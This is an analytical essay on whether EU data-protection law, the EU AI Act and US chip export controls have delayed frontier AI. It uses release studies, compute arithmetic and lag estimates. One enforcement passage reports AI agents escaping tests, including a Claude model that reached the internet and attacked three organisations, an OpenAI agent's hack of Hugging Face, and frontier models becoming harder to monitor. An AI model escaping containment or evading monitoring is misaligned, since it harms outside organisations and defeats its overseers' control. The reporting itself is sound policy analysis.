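Outsiders seldom see a developer's original schedule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, makes this point about Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January. No law required this delay, but a delay caused by a rule would be just as hard to verify. Only Anthropic's own documents give the original date, and nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic had already told investors in its share-sale filing that it was delaying the run by more than a month. Because a false statement in such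 a filing carries legal risk, even this critic accepts that the company changed its schedule in some way.

Filings are weaker evidence about a rule's effects. In its filing, Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies list risks like this to protect themselves if things go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that any measure had slowed Anthropic down.

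Modelling is useful for effects that nobody can observe yet, and AI Futures Project has used it to estimate how Anthropic's delay will affect the wider frontier. But a model can't establish that a rule caused a delay if that is already assumed in its inputs. For example, Janßen and colleagues calculate that the GDPR will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, based on removing 47.2% of apps from a simulated market. If the law caused only half of the fall in new apps, the true loss would be smaller.

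### From one company's delay to the frontier

Even a proven delay at one company may hardly affect the frontier. Suppose developer A would reach some capability on day 100 and developer B on day 110. If a rule delays A by 42 days, to day 142, B still gets there on day 110, so the rule delays the frontier by only 10 days.

| What the rule does | A arrives | B arrives | Frontier moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
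| Nothing | Day 100 | Day 110 | 0 days |
| Delays A by 42 days | Day 142 | Day 110 | 10 days |
| Delays B by 42 days | Day 100 | Day 152 | 0 days |
| Delays both by 42 days | Day 142 | Day 152 | 42 days |
| Delays both, but A keeps working at half speed | Day 121 | Day 152 | 21 days |
| Delays only A, which keeps working at 80% speed | Day 108.4 | Day 110 | 8.4 days |

The last two rows matter because a company rarely stops all its research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects this to make up for some of the lost time. If A works at a fraction *f* of its normal speed during a delay of *d* days, it loses (1 − *f*)*d* days. The frontier is delayed by the smaller of (1 − *f*)*d* and 10 + *b* days, where *b* is the number of days B loses.

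So a rule that affects only the leader can slow development by no more than the leader's head start. This assumes that B's progress doesn't depend on A's. If B is only 10 days behind because it studies A's models as they come out, delaying A will delay B too. The calculation also covers only one capability. Whether the next one arrives late depends on whether A catches up and whether B can keep up the pace as the new leader.

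### Hard cases

Some of a rule's largest effects may be on projects that never start, which leave no date to measure. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey couldn't reach developers who had gone out of business. For frontier AI, the equivalent might be a data centre that nobody applied to build. A cancelled chip order or a withdrawn permit application would be better evidence than an executive's recollection.

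Companies may also respond to a rule before it takes effect. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it applied. Janßen and colleagues argue that new apps should become rarer in advance, since developers look ahead when deciding what to build, while existing apps should stay until developers have to pay compliance costs. A study that starts on the day a law takes effect will therefore miss some of the slowdown. But a researcher who can pick any start date in a two-year window will probably find a drop to attribute to the law. It is safer to choose a start date, such as the day the final text became public, before looking at the data.

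A company with a late product has an incentive to blame regulation, because that is less embarrassing than admitting the product wasn't ready, and it may help with lobbying. The company can also present a technical delay as responsible caution. It helps to check whether the company launched on time in places without the rule, whether it gave investors and legislators the same explanation, and whether it launched soon after the obstacle disappeared. These checks can mislead too, since some companies prefer to launch everywhere at once.

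Work can also move to another country. Before 1962, US drug companies usually launched their discoveries at home first. Grabowski and colleagues found that afterwards a growing share went on sale in Britain first, or only there. Such moves reduce a rule's worldwide effect but make the difference between countries look bigger, because one country gains what the other loses. Developers can also change their methods, for instance by putting more work into efficient algorithms when they can't buy enough chips.

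Finally, a rule may speed up a rival if customers, staff or chips move to it. In the two-developer example, if A's delay helps B finish on day 104, the frontier is delayed by only four days, and if B finishes on day 95, the rule has brought the capability forward. Grace relays an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander that slowing the US would let developers elsewhere get ahead. That could matter even if the date hardly changed, so it makes sense to record who reached a capability first as well as when.

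### Five questions and a threshold

These problems suggest five questions to ask about any rule:

1. What did it delay: research, training, internal use, release, or availability in one country?
2. Whom did it delay, and could others carry on?
3. How long was the delay, after allowing for work that continued?
4. Was the rule the cause, or would the delay have happened anyway?
5. Did the frontier itself move, or did another developer reach the same capability at about the same time?

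Answering the last question yes or no also requires a threshold. I think 30 days is reasonable, so a rule meaningfully slowed frontier development if it more likely than not delayed the best capability anywhere by at least that long. If time horizons double every four months, 30 days is about a quarter of a doubling. The choice is partly arbitrary. Someone who wants time for new safety research might set the bar at 90 days or more, and the open letter that Bengio signed asked for a six-month pause. A company racing a close rival might care about a one-week delay.

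In the two-developer example, delaying only A moves the frontier by 10 days, which is a meaningful delay if the threshold is seven days but not if it is 30. Delaying both developers by 42 days is meaningful at a threshold of 30 days but not at 90. If A keeps working at half speed, the same rule no longer causes a meaningful delay at the 30-day threshold either. Whether we ask about users' access or the frontier can matter more than which threshold we choose. People in China who wanted to use ERNIE Bot waited six months, longer than any of these thresholds, but the wait didn't delay the frontier because stronger American models already existed.

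A threshold can also hide small delays that add up. Four rules that each delayed the frontier by 10 days would all fail the 30-day test, yet together they could delay it by 40 days if the delays came one after another. If the delays overlapped, the total might still be only 10 days, since a developer waiting for a power connection loses no extra time by waiting for chips at the same time. Grace criticises assuming that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". Reporting the estimated delay in days, with its range of uncertainty, avoids that mistake and lets readers apply their own threshold.

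## European data protection law and the EU AI Act

Europeans have sometimes waited weeks or months for AI models that Americans could already use, and companies have often blamed European law. Two laws matter most. The GDPR, the data protection law that probably deterred many new apps, covers any use of personal data, including training a model on it. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers AI models and products. The GDPR accounts for most of the delays on record.

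### What the GDPR asks of a developer

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable person, even if they posted it publicly. Web text contains a lot of it, so a company that trains on web text needs one of the legal grounds the GDPR allows. Developers can't get consent from everyone who appears on billions of web pages, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", arguing that they need the data for a genuine purpose and that this need outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A regulator may disagree, possibly after the company has finished the model.

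Other duties are just as hard to apply to language models. The law firm King & Spalding (2025), summarising a report on the subject, lists data minimisation, transparency and accuracy as the main difficulties. Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires, but models generally improve with more text. Transparency means telling people what happens to their data, but a developer can't contact most of the people whose names it scrapes. Accuracy is difficult because a chatbot can invent a criminal record for a real person, and its developer can't correct this as easily as an entry in a database.

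In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for training on personal data, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form people could use to object to training on their data. OpenAI did not have to retrain any models, and ChatGPT stayed available in other countries throughout.

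Models that handle images, sound and video have had more trouble than text models, probably in part because a face or voice identifies someone by itself, while software can strip many names and phone numbers out of text. The GDPR also has stricter rules for biometric data, meaning physical features processed to identify a particular person. An ordinary photograph counts only once someone processes it that way, and lawyers can argue about whether a given model does so. Live video adds another problem because an assistant built into glasses also films passers-by who never agreed to it.

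Meta had such glasses in mind in July 2024, when it said it would not release its coming multimodal models (which work with images, audio and video as well as text) in the EU. An Axios report, *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, says Meta was concerned about how to train on European customers' data under the GDPR, not about the AI Act. Meta planned to publish the models under an open licence, so its decision also shut out European companies that wanted to build on them, and could have stopped foreign companies from selling products containing them in Europe. Meta still planned to release a larger text-only model in the EU.

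### The study of 375 releases

The best evidence on how often companies delay or withhold models in Europe is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and examines whether each reached the EU and the UK as early as the US. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

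GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases in all, but 11% of 375 models is only about 41. The figures fit together if a model that arrived late in both places counts twice, with about 41 cases in the EU and 27 in the UK. In that case, 18% (68 of 375) would overstate the share of models that arrived late or never. The number of separate models would be between 41 and 68, and probably near the lower end, since the UK likely missed many of the same models as the EU.

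The researchers name regulation as the primary cause in 56 of the 68 cases. They attribute nine others to something else, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the remaining three have neither label. At least 29 of the 56 must be EU cases, even if regulation was the primary cause of every UK case. By this count, regulation was the main reason the four companies held back between 8% and 11% of their releases in the EU.

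That range depends on whether GovAI identified the causes correctly. It relied on public sources, calls its attributions tentative, and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause. Companies have an incentive to blame the law when a product is late, so any errors probably overstate the role of regulation, although some companies may have kept quiet about legal problems. Even if GovAI were wrong about a third of the 56 cases, regulation would still be the main cause in most cases (37 of 68).

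Press coverage has been less careful than the study. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, writes that the rules are stalling the adoption of AI, which the study did not measure. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, says in the article that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", led companies to delay or withhold models, a firmer claim than the one in the study's summary.

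Counting releases gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model, so it doesn't show whether people had to wait for the best one. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, in 2024, when Anthropic made Claude 3 Opus available on its web app there 71 days later than in the United States. European developers could still build products with the model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

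Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK. They restricted some models, such as Claude Mythos, to selected organisations, and Europeans later lost access to Anthropic models because of American export controls. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now limit European access more than regulation does.

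### Legal doubt or political pressure

If companies withheld models mainly to put pressure on European lawmakers, the 56 cases would be evidence of lobbying more than of the law's effects. Meta's behaviour gives some support to this suspicion. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta intended to release the same models in the UK, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Regulators in both Ireland and Britain had asked Meta in June 2024 to pause its plans to train on users' public posts, so its legal position in the two places looked similar. Withholding a finished model also does nothing for the people whose data was used to train it. Meta was still willing to release a text-only model, which raises many of the same questions about scraped data.

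Companies have also blamed laws that did not yet apply to them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) surveyed delayed products in November 2024 and found a different law cited in each case: the GDPR for Meta, the AI Act for OpenAI, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, for Apple. The AI Act's first duties did not apply until February 2025. OpenAI may have been preparing for them, but it may also have used the Act as an excuse.

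The evidence for real legal doubt is stronger overall. Italy had shown that a regulator could cut off a popular product within days, and GDPR fines can be heavy. The difference between the EU and the UK doesn't show that Meta was bluffing, because two authorities can apply nearly the same text in different ways. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Images and video also caused more trouble than text. A lobbying campaign would have no particular reason to treat text differently, but the pattern fits a legal explanation because the law is less clear for images and video.

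The timing also suggests that companies were not withholding models to frighten lawmakers. In the first half of 2026, EU lawmakers were negotiating changes to the AI Act and also had proposals to amend the GDPR before them. A company using this tactic would have had the most to gain in those months, but GovAI found no delayed public releases. Stronger competition may partly explain this, because by then a company that stayed out of Europe was losing customers to its rivals, but companies would still have given up the tactic when it could have been most useful.

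Legal uncertainty is therefore the better explanation for most of the cases. Meta's case is more mixed, because a company with real doubts will choose the cautious option more readily if the delay also helps its argument against the law. Only Meta's internal legal advice from mid-2024 could show how much each motive mattered.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for frontier developers depend mainly on training compute. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

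Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires developers to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, but they do not need permission to train or sell it.

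The law states these duties broadly, so the EU also published a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed none of it but is still bound by the law, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

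The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU changed several of the dates in July 2026 through amendments called the AI Omnibus.

| Date | What begins to apply | Who is mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | Companies that sell or use such systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; labelling of AI-generated content | Model developers; makers of chatbots and image tools |
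| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | Makers of image and video tools |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | Model developers |
| 2 December 2027 (postponed) | Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education | Makers and users of such systems |
| 2 August 2028 (postponed) | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | Manufacturers |

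Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the postponement for high-risk systems significant. It will matter much more to a company that sells software for screening job applicants than to a frontier developer, whose own duties began on schedule. The changes that would help developers most are in a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers split off the AI amendments to pass them quickly, and that the GDPR proposal is still under negotiation. The EU has therefore relaxed the AI Act, which GovAI could not link to any delays, but has not yet changed the GDPR, which GovAI could link to delays.

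GovAI did not find strong evidence against the AI Act, but this offers limited reassurance because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the eight years GovAI studied, and nobody could enforce them then. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

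### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a company to fix problems. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, a lower maximum than the GDPR's. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though how far it may examine pre-release research is now disputed.

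Compliance was patchy when these powers began. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, looked for the required summaries of training data and published its results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of the summaries it found a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness, and no developer had listed which websites it had crawled. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer to have published one. AIAL is a critical judge, and it may have missed some summaries because companies had put them in obscure places. Still, a company that can sell a model with a missing or nearly useless summary has little reason to delay its release to write a better one.

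The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August had been very cooperative. Answering a request takes lawyers' and engineers' time, but the request doesn't stop a company from training or selling anything while it prepares its answer.

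A more serious case concerns agents that escaped from tests. Besides OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *"AI must remain under human direction"* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

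In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the decision was still pending, so in four months of enforcement the Commission had not fined either company or restricted its models.

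In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners ask EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also argue that the strictest duties rest on what companies say about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims. The AI Office may struggle to do that soon, since 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The EU also faces opposing pressure from President Trump, who has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

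### Access and training

Nearly all the recorded effects in Europe are delays in availability. The companies were already offering the same models elsewhere, so the frontier had already advanced. Taylor Wessing expected such delays to be short, and they mainly meant that users in Europe had to wait.

GovAI's method compares European release dates with American ones, so it could not have detected a slowdown in training. If a company had postponed its American launch by two months to finish its European paperwork and then launched everywhere on the same day, the study would have recorded no delay. The fall in delays since 2024 could include some cases like this. Nothing in the study suggests that they were common, but it can't rule that out.

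The GDPR is more likely to have slowed training, since it applies to training itself and not only to the finished product. Meta did not begin training on its European users' public posts until May 2025, almost a year after the Irish regulator's request. That probably made its models somewhat worse at European languages and local knowledge. But Meta kept building models with other data, and it was not the leading developer at the time, so even a real delay there would have done little to slow the frontier. METR found that data was not holding Anthropic back in October 2026, which also makes a large effect unlikely now. The GDPR may have harmed Europe more by discouraging new AI companies there. GovAI's study covers four companies, all American, so it can't show whether that happened.

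The AI Act has had even less opportunity to slow training. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others. A developer that only experiments with an unreleased model therefore seems to be outside the Act, but may come under it if it uses the model to operate its chatbot.

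The dispute over the escaped agents will test where that boundary lies. Lawyers have argued that both incidents are exempt because they happened during testing. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act, while it does not apply during a test, does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

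If the Commission's view prevails, a developer could be liable in Europe for an experiment in California that goes wrong, and would therefore have a reason to strengthen its test environments before running a new model in them. That could slow research a little, which delaying the release of a web app did not do. But the effect might be close to zero, because OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons of their own to stop their agents from hacking other companies, and may already have done most of what the Commission would ask.

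## Controls on Chinese developers by Washington and Beijing

The European laws mostly held back finished products. American controls on AI chips limit a resource needed for training, so they could slow development itself, at least in China. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. Chinese developers are still only months behind American ones, and people disagree about whether this means the controls have failed. Beijing has its own rules, including limits on buying the American chips that Washington now allows.

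### What Washington restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

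The first rule required a licence for chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed matters because thousands of chips constantly exchange results while they train a model. Nvidia made a version of the H100 with a slower connection, the H800, and sold it legally in China until BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to fit under the new limit. The H20 is weak at training but has faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running finished models.

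| Date | What Washington did | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips with high TPP and fast connections, and for advanced chipmaking tools | No H100; H800 still legal |
| October 2023 | Dropped the connection test | No H800; H20 still legal |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Chinese chipmakers lose legal supplies of foreign memory |
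| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 for a 15% share of revenue | H20 sales may resume |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review of the H200 and similar chips | H200 legal with a licence; newer Blackwell and Rubin chips still banned |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large amounts of rented compute abroad | Foreign data centres need permission to serve Chinese companies |

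In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China, but by December it had agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25% US tariff, a cap on sales to China at half of sales to US customers, and a ban on using production capacity that Americans needed. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster, so officials do not seem to have used these conditions to stall.

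The controls on chipmaking tools have been steadier. American, Dutch and Japanese rules keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from getting past processes equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

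### From chips to compute

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. The average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the processing performance of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip has 3.9 times. In total processing performance, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at slightly under 4% of Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Huawei's share of useful work is probably smaller still, because its software is less mature.

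Memory is the tightest limit. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Half of the 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory and are better suited to processing users' prompts than to training.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate of Chinese production. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. This implies Chinese output equivalent to roughly 250,000 H200s. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so this output would be only about 1% of Nvidia's on Epoch's count. Epoch also gets about 1% if Huawei uses only high-bandwidth memory made in China, so most of the difference between the two estimates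 may come from what each counts as domestic production.

Chinese executives have described a shortage of chips and computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into research. Executives whose models are behind have a reason to blame the shortage, but Tencent's statement is stronger evidence because misleading investors is risky.

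### The expected lag and the measured one

Suppose the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a Chinese developer always has a share *s* of what the leader has. If everything else is equal, the developer reaches each level of compute later than the leader by

*L* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) years.

With fourfold growth and a tenth of the compute, *L* is ln(10)/ln(4), or about 1.7 years. IFP puts growth in training compute nearer to fivefold, which shortens the lag to 1.4 years. If Chinese developers relied entirely on Huawei's 4%, they would be about 2.4 years behind at fourfold growth, but they also use older Nvidia chips and rent newer ones abroad. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the US. Even if Chinese companies could use all the rest, which is a far too generous assumption, they would have a third as much as the Americans and be about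 nine and a half months behind.

Published estimates of the gap are mostly smaller. They compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

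Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. The gap in cybersecurity seems wider. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers slightly older models and reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten, the widest estimate, on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

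The last column of this table reverses the formula, to show what share of the leader's compute would produce each lag at fourfold growth.

| Comparison | Lag | Share of compute that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | 3 months | 70% |
| General index, Epoch AI | 4 months | 63% |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6–7 months | 45–50% |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 31–40% |
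| Illustrative developer with a tenth of the compute | 20 months | 10% |

If a developer had a tenth of the leader's compute but was only three months behind, it would be getting about seven times as much from each chip as assumed in the simple arithmetic.

Some of this discrepancy comes from how people measure the gap. All the comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they leave out models like the three Anthropic had not yet released in early November. The gap in development must therefore be larger than the gap in released models, perhaps by months. Any delay to an American release also makes Chinese developers look closer than they are. Raschka's figure was 64 days when Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

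Factors other than chips also matter. Amazon has plenty of chips and faces no export controls on buying them, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same measure, nearly twice the lag of Moonshot's model.

### How Chinese developers narrow the gap

Probably the largest reason for the discrepancy is that the arithmetic treats all progress as if it came from compute. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes only 20% to 40% of progress to larger training runs and data, and the rest to better algorithms. If a Chinese developer with a tenth of the compute learned of every new method as soon as the Americans did, it would be only four to eight months behind (20% to 40% of 20 months). That range covers most of the measured gaps. It is somewhat too optimistic, because American companies keep many methods secret and finding new ones takes compute, so the other explanations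 still account for part of the discrepancy.

Chinese companies have been able to use advanced American chips by renting them abroad. The 2023 rule stopped them from buying advanced chips for use in other countries, but it did not say whether they could rent them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and data centres there sold computing time to China. BIS now maintains that this was always illegal, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that treated computing as a service outside the export rules. For three years, the controls therefore restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power much less than their purchases of chips.

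The rule of November 2026 is meant to end this. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, chips anywhere in the world now need a licence if they are going to a data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

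AI chips also reach China through smuggling, though nobody knows how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That is small compared with Nvidia's sales, but a few tens of thousands of chips in one place would be enough for a large training run. Smuggling memory would help Huawei only to a limited extent. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

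Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. A stronger model's answers can replace expensive data and experiments, so a developer that is behind gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. The number of exchanges is evidence that someone collected a lot of data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved any model.

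Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But the anonymous source behind the story told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so it can hardly have caused the missed November release. At least part of the first delay therefore seems to come from American companies protecting their models rather than from regulation.

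The rule's own effects would come later. Moonshot is more exposed than most because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. If no better open-weight model came out before July 2027, Raschka's measure would show a lag of about ten months. A gap that long is unlikely because other Chinese developers depend less on foreign data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

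Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two pressures affect different stages of training. Safeguards against distillation slow the later training that improves an existing model, so their effects appear first. Losing rented compute has more effect on the long pretraining runs behind a new flagship. If Chan is right, the gap measured in late 2026 is a poor measure of the November rule's effect, and a fair test would compare models whose pretraining began after the licence deadline of 17 February 2027.

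### Serving users and hiring researchers

A company needs chips to run a model as well as to train it, and measures of capability don't show whether it has enough. DeepSeek's models were among the most popular in the world in February 2025, yet the company temporarily had to stop accepting new payments from developers because its servers were full. IFP expects running models to take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. It also estimates that the two million H200s Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January would equal the compute of about one lab the size of OpenAI.

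A shortage here can also slow development, because a company short of chips has to choose between its customers and its researchers, as Lin said Alibaba did. Researchers increasingly need to run models too, and few Chinese companies could give each researcher as much AI agent time as OpenAI does.

The chip controls may also make it harder for Chinese companies to hire. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes these companies struggling to recruit researchers in the US, because a lack of compute leaves less freedom to try new ideas and the pay is roughly an eighth as high. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. The pay gap alone could account for much of this, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the chip controls.

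### DeepSeek and the effects of scarcity

Supporters and critics of the controls both cite DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek V3, trained on 2,048 H800s, the chips with the slowed connection. DeepSeek reported the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost around $5.6 million. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. On a composite of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

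Critics of export controls conclude that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive, and DeepSeek's work partly supports them. Its engineers wrote low-level code to reduce the time chips spent idle while waiting for data from other chips, a delay that the H800's slow connection made worse. They also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one piece of text. A company with as many chips as it wanted would have had less reason to do all this. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a related argument, that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers grow.

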